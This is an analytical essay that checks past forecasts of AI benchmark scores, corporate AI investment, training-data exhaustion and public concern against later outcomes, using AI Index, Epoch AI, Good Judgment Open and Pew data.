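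In its summary, the institute does not name the source it used to decide each outcome. It can't have used the 2024 Index for the three benchmark questions, because the Index's scores stop in January 2024. The omission matters for MATH. According to Steinhardt, the experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. If the institute accepted the same 94.8% score as Metaculus, those percentiles imply about a 5% probability of a score that high, but the institute reports 21.4%. It may have accepted a lower score or combined the individual answers in another way.

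In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above Minerva's recent score. Steinhardt concluded that they had failed to predict Minerva, and suggested that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard of it in time. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, but not by enough. Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' disadvantage seems specific to AI.

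### What a saturated benchmark can't measure

Suppose 5% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, so that even a perfect model scores about 95%. This is realistic, since Epoch AI cites an error rate of 5% to 10% for SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had already checked for mistakes. If a crowd forecasts 70% and the best model scores 94%, the forecast is 24 points too low. That gap is only a minimum for the size of the error, because a model that can only just answer the hardest questions would get about the same score as one that could answer far harder ones.

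The same gain in percentage points also removes a larger share of a model's mistakes at higher scores. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of them, while going from 90% to 95% removes half. The best evidence about the size of a forecasting error therefore comes from benchmarks with scores near the middle of the range, such as MATH in June 2022, at 50.3%. For MMLU, which was outside the middle of the range at the end of 2023, the number of years by which a score came early is a better measure than the number of points.

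Critics make a more basic objection, that high scores overstate what models can do. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the 2020 paper that introduced the MMLU benchmark, raised this concern because models were beating people on language benchmarks while remaining well below human level at understanding language. Epoch AI gives more recent reasons. Companies optimise their models for the benchmarks they advertise. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a model can sometimes guess the final answer from an informal argument. The tasks in RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

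The main counter-evidence is AI companies' revenue. In a survey at the start of 2025, the median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Customers may be paying for less than expert ability, but they are unlikely to pay that much for models that only do well on exams.

Unsolved mathematics problems better answer the objection that a model memorised the answers or was tuned to them, because they have no answer key. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits having expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights, and having given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked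 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for such a result was about 2054.

That settles the objection for mathematics but not for messier work. Todd also notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as most forecasters expected.

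### Competition mathematics and planning since 2023

The 2024 AI Index team judged that AI was still worse than people at competition mathematics, planning and commonsense reasoning about pictures. The judgment about mathematics was correct when the team collected the data, but it was soon out of date. AI scored 94.8% on MATH, above the human baseline, before the end of 2024. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. After the Navier–Stokes result, competition problems are no longer a useful test of the best models.

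The statement about planning is harder to grade. It is based on PlanBench, in which a model must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. GPT-4 produced a correct plan for 34.3% of 600 problems, and an earlier model did so for 6.8%. The Index's table has no human score, so it shows that GPT-4 was bad at planning but not how far it was behind people.

Later evidence about planning is mostly indirect. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Todd reports that this reached three hours in April 2026. On OSWorld, a set of simple jobs on a computer desktop, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025. A three-hour programming task requires putting many steps in order, so models have certainly become better at planning in that sense. But a model writing code can run it and correct mistakes, while a model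 solving a PlanBench puzzle has to get the whole plan right in advance. The Index's claim about planning is probably out of date too, though these results don't prove it.

### Two recent gradings that disagree

Epoch AI, with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, reviewed forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. A score of 1 on RE-Bench is the level of human experts.

| Benchmark | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
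|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters did far better than the 2021 crowd. Their uncertainty was also reasonable, since between 70% and 87% of their 80% intervals contained the result, depending on the benchmark. On Cybench, where they did worst, many had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous.

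Todd reviewed the 18 months to October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had joined the LEAP forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The actual score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

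The two gradings disagree less than they seem to, because they cover different groups of forecasters. The AI Digest recruited its forecasters mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's forecast for the end of 2026. LEAP includes superforecasters and members of the public, who expected much slower progress.

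The close match on FrontierMath was also partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the model's reported score of about 24% changed the forecasts. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was around 30% below the actual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward. The overall median of 40% combines forecasts from both periods.

The periods also differ. In 2025, Todd was unsure whether the previous year's faster progress would last, and often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and even recent forecasts have lagged behind it. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a mid-January prediction of the length of software task that models would complete half the time. By early March, the prediction already looked too low.

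## Forecasts about investment, training data and public worry

Graders had to match forecasts of cost and benchmark scores to the data afterward. But for at least one forecast about investment, the question's rules named the 2024 Index in advance as the resolution source, meaning the publication that would decide the outcome.

### The $300 billion question

On January 24, 2023, the public forecasting website Good Judgment Open opened the question *Will total global corporate investment in AI in 2023 reach or exceed* (2023), with a threshold of $300 billion. Under its rules, the 2023 total "as first published" in the 2024 Index would decide the answer. The rules included the 2021 total, $176.47 billion, as background, so a yes seemed to need growth of 70% in two years. The final crowd forecast, from 81 forecasters, gave yes a probability of 23.85%.

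The AI Index put the 2023 total at $189.16 billion, so the answer was no. The crowd's squared error was 0.2385², or about 0.057. That is a good score, since zero is perfect and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, but one question isn't enough to tell whether the forecasters' probabilities were reliable.

The final forecast probably also makes the crowd look more accurate than it was. The site ranks participants by relative Brier score, which is a participant's squared error, summed over both answers and averaged over time, minus the crowd's median error. The best score on this question was −1.05. Because errors can't be negative, the median error must have been at least 1.05, which corresponds to a forecast of about 72% for yes. For much of 2023, then, the typical participant seems to have expected investment to pass $300 billion.

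That mistake was understandable, because some AI investment was booming. Private investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) rose eight- or ninefold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But the total also includes mergers and acquisitions, which fell from $117 billion to $81 billion, more than offsetting that increase. Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2025), which republishes the series, notes that it excludes publicly traded companies and what firms spend on their own research and infrastructure. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted that Microsoft and Google would spend heavily on data centres and still have got this question wrong.

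### Why "as first published" matters

The investment totals come from Quid, a data company, and they change from one edition of the Index to the next:

| Year of investment | 2022 edition | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $176.5 billion | $276.1 billion | $337.4 billion | $360.7 billion | $360.7 billion |
| 2022 | | $189.6 billion | $235.0 billion | $253.3 billion | $253.3 billion |
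| 2023 | | | $189.2 billion | $201.0 billion | $201.0 billion |

The total for 2021 has doubled since its first publication. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) explains that Quid keeps adding companies to its database, which raises the totals for past years. The database covered over 6 million companies for the 2022 edition and over 8 million a year later.

Some deals also moved from one year to another. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) lists Microsoft's $19.8 billion purchase of Nuance, a speech-recognition company, among the biggest deals of 2021, but the next edition lists it as the biggest deal of 2022. The $8 billion purchase of Avast, a security company, moved in the same way. The buyers announced both deals in 2021 and completed them in 2022, which probably explains the change. Although these deals moved out of 2021, the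 total for that year rose by $100 billion in the later edition.

The words "as first published" have not affected the answer for 2023 so far. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) raised the total to $201 billion, still far below the threshold, and the 2026 edition kept that figure. The answer to the same question about 2021 would have been no in the 2022 and 2023 editions and yes in every edition since. If the 2023 total had doubled as the 2021 total did, it would have reached about $380 billion, and without those three words the participants could have argued over the result for years.

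The revisions can also mislead anyone who compares first-published figures. The totals for 2022 and 2023 were first published as $189.6 billion and $189.2 billion, which suggests that investment was flat, but within the 2024 edition it fell by about 20% in 2023. Growth rates taken from a single edition have been much more stable than the totals. Between the first edition to report them and the latest, the fall in 2022 changed from 31% to 30% and the fall in 2023 from 19% to 21%. A question about the percentage change within one edition is therefore a better test of forecasts about AI than a question about the total, which also depends on revisions to Quid's database.

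Investment passed $300 billion soon afterward, rising from $253 billion in 2024 to $582 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In the same data, investment had already passed $300 billion in 2021, before the question opened.

### The projection that text would run out

The 2024 Index also passed on a forecast made by someone else. Developers train language models on growing amounts of text, and Epoch AI had projected when they would use up the existing supply. The AI Index reproduced these dates, with 90% intervals in brackets:

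| Type of data | From past growth in datasets | Adjusted for available computation |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 [2023.5 to 2025.7] | 2024.1 [2023.2 to 2025.3] |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 [2028.4 to 2039.2] | 2040.5 [2034.6 to 2048.9] |
| Images | 2046 [2037 to 2062.8] | 2038.8 [2032 to 2049.8] |

Both methods estimate when developers' demand for data will catch up with the supply. The first projects demand by extending the past growth in the size of training datasets. The second adjusts that growth for how much computation developers are likely to have, since training on more data takes more computation.

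The two methods' estimates differ by eight years for low-quality text but by less than five months for high-quality text. Epoch AI estimated that developers had already nearly used up the high-quality supply, so the assumed growth rate hardly affected the result. The result depended mainly on how much text counted as high-quality. Both methods used the same estimate of that supply, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimate was right.

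The earlier median, 2024.1, falls in early February 2024, about two months before the Index came out in April. The Index still summarised the forecast as a possibility for "by 2024", without checking whether it had come true.

Epoch AI replaced the projection in June 2024. Its researchers had concluded that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as books and other edited text, and that a model could train on the same text several times with little loss. Both conclusions increase the estimate of usable supply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the newer range as 2026 to 2032, which begins after both old 90% intervals for high-quality text ended. However, the two projections cover different supplies, so the second doesn't strictly prove the first wrong.

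A strict grading of the forecast may never be possible, because developers of the largest models no longer disclose how much text they use and "high-quality" has no agreed definition. Some leading researchers have said that good human-written text has run out, which they call "peak data". If they are right, a narrow version of the original forecast may have come true roughly on time.

Later benchmark scores show that models kept improving, despite the worry behind the forecast that they would stop. Developers found ways to do more with the text they had. Stanford HAI describes a shift toward removing duplicates and choosing better examples. Olmo 3, an open model developed this way, was trained on much less text than its leading competitors. It scored 78% on a 2025 high-school mathematics competition, while the leading models scored between 91% and 96%. Its score is impressive for its size,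 but the gap is larger than the report's word "comparable" suggests.

Text written by AI has been less useful as training data than its supporters hoped. The 2024 Index described experiments in which models trained mainly on other models' output lost the rarer parts of the data and became repetitive. Later work found that keeping some human data prevents this. Mixing human and AI-written text can make the first, general stage of training five to ten times faster, but the finished model is no better than one trained on human data. AI-written text has been more useful in later stages, when developers teach a model particular skills.

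New human writing is getting harder to separate from AI-generated text. The research firm Graphite estimates that AI has generated more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. Companies have started paying for text they can trust, and in May 2025 Amazon licensed New York Times articles for training. I think the original projection was wrong about the practical limit, and whether it was right about the narrow one is still undecided.

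### Public worry since 2022

There are fewer forecasts to test against opinion surveys, the third kind of evidence in the Index. Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks American adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited.

| Survey date | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
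|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with an explanation of what they do, so the 2021 row is not quite comparable with the others. The 2024 AI Index gives the 2022 figure as 37%, but that is Pew's result for 2021. The correct rise from 2022 to 2023 is 14 points.

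Nearly all of the rise in worry happened in the eight months after December 2022, when ChatGPT was only a few weeks old. Since August 2023, the share of worried Americans has stayed between 50% and 52%, although AI has become far more capable. A forecast that extended the 2023 jump, or assumed that worry would rise with AI's abilities, would have been badly wrong. A forecast of no change would have missed by 14 points if made in December 2022, but by at most two if made in August 2023.

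Overall concern has been stable, but Pew Research Center (2026) reports that it has continued to rise among young adults. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years also rose, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

In a 2023 survey of many countries by the polling firm Ipsos, 52% of people said AI products and services made them nervous, 13 points more than in 2022. The share who expected AI to affect their lives dramatically within three to five years rose from 60% to 66%. Pew's figure is also 52%, but this is a coincidence because the questions differ. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, and someone can be nervous about AI products and still be more excited than concerned.

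None of the forecasters discussed so far predicted the results of these polls, so the polls can't be used to score them. It would be easy to write a forecasting question that could be scored this way, since Pew has kept the same wording since 2022.

### Worry, testing and recorded harm

The surveys measure what people believe, so they don't show whether forecasts of harm were right. Worry can rise because of news coverage while harm stays the same, and it can also lead to precautions that prevent harm. The 71% who expect fewer jobs are making their own forecast, which can be checked in the 2040s. So far the evidence on jobs is mixed. According to Stanford HAI, employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, but overall employment data do not show large-scale job losses.

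A survey of companies has the same limitation. For the 2024 Index, researchers from Stanford and the consulting firm Accenture asked more than 1,000 organisations which AI risks were relevant to them, given their plans for using AI. Privacy and data governance came first, at 51%, and security and reliability were also among the main concerns. Because the answers depend on those plans, a company that doesn't use AI to choose employees has little reason to list unfair hiring, even if it is common elsewhere.

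Tests of the models themselves would be a better way to check forecasts of harm. But the AI Index found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other leading developers mostly used different benchmarks for responsible AI, which covers problems such as bias and false statements. There was therefore no common score for judging a 2022 prediction that the best models would become safer or more dangerous. Developers do report many of the same capability benchmarks, although those benchmarks are flawed.

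The Index's most direct record of harm is its count of incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. The database listed 123 incidents for 2023, about a third more than for 2022.

An incident enters this count only if someone notices it, connects it to AI and reports it, and all three became more likely as AI became famous. Use of AI was also growing quickly, so incidents per user could have fallen while the total rose. A wrongful arrest and an embarrassing chatbot reply can each count as one incident.

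The incident count also changes after publication, as the investment totals do. The 2025 edition reported 233 incidents for 2024, a rise of 56.4%, which implies about 149 for 2023 instead of the original 123. That is an increase of 21%, close to the 24% increase in the first revision of the 2022 investment total. A forecast of how many incidents the database will list can be graded if the question specifies which edition of the Index to use. Grading a forecast of deaths or financial losses would require counting those directly.
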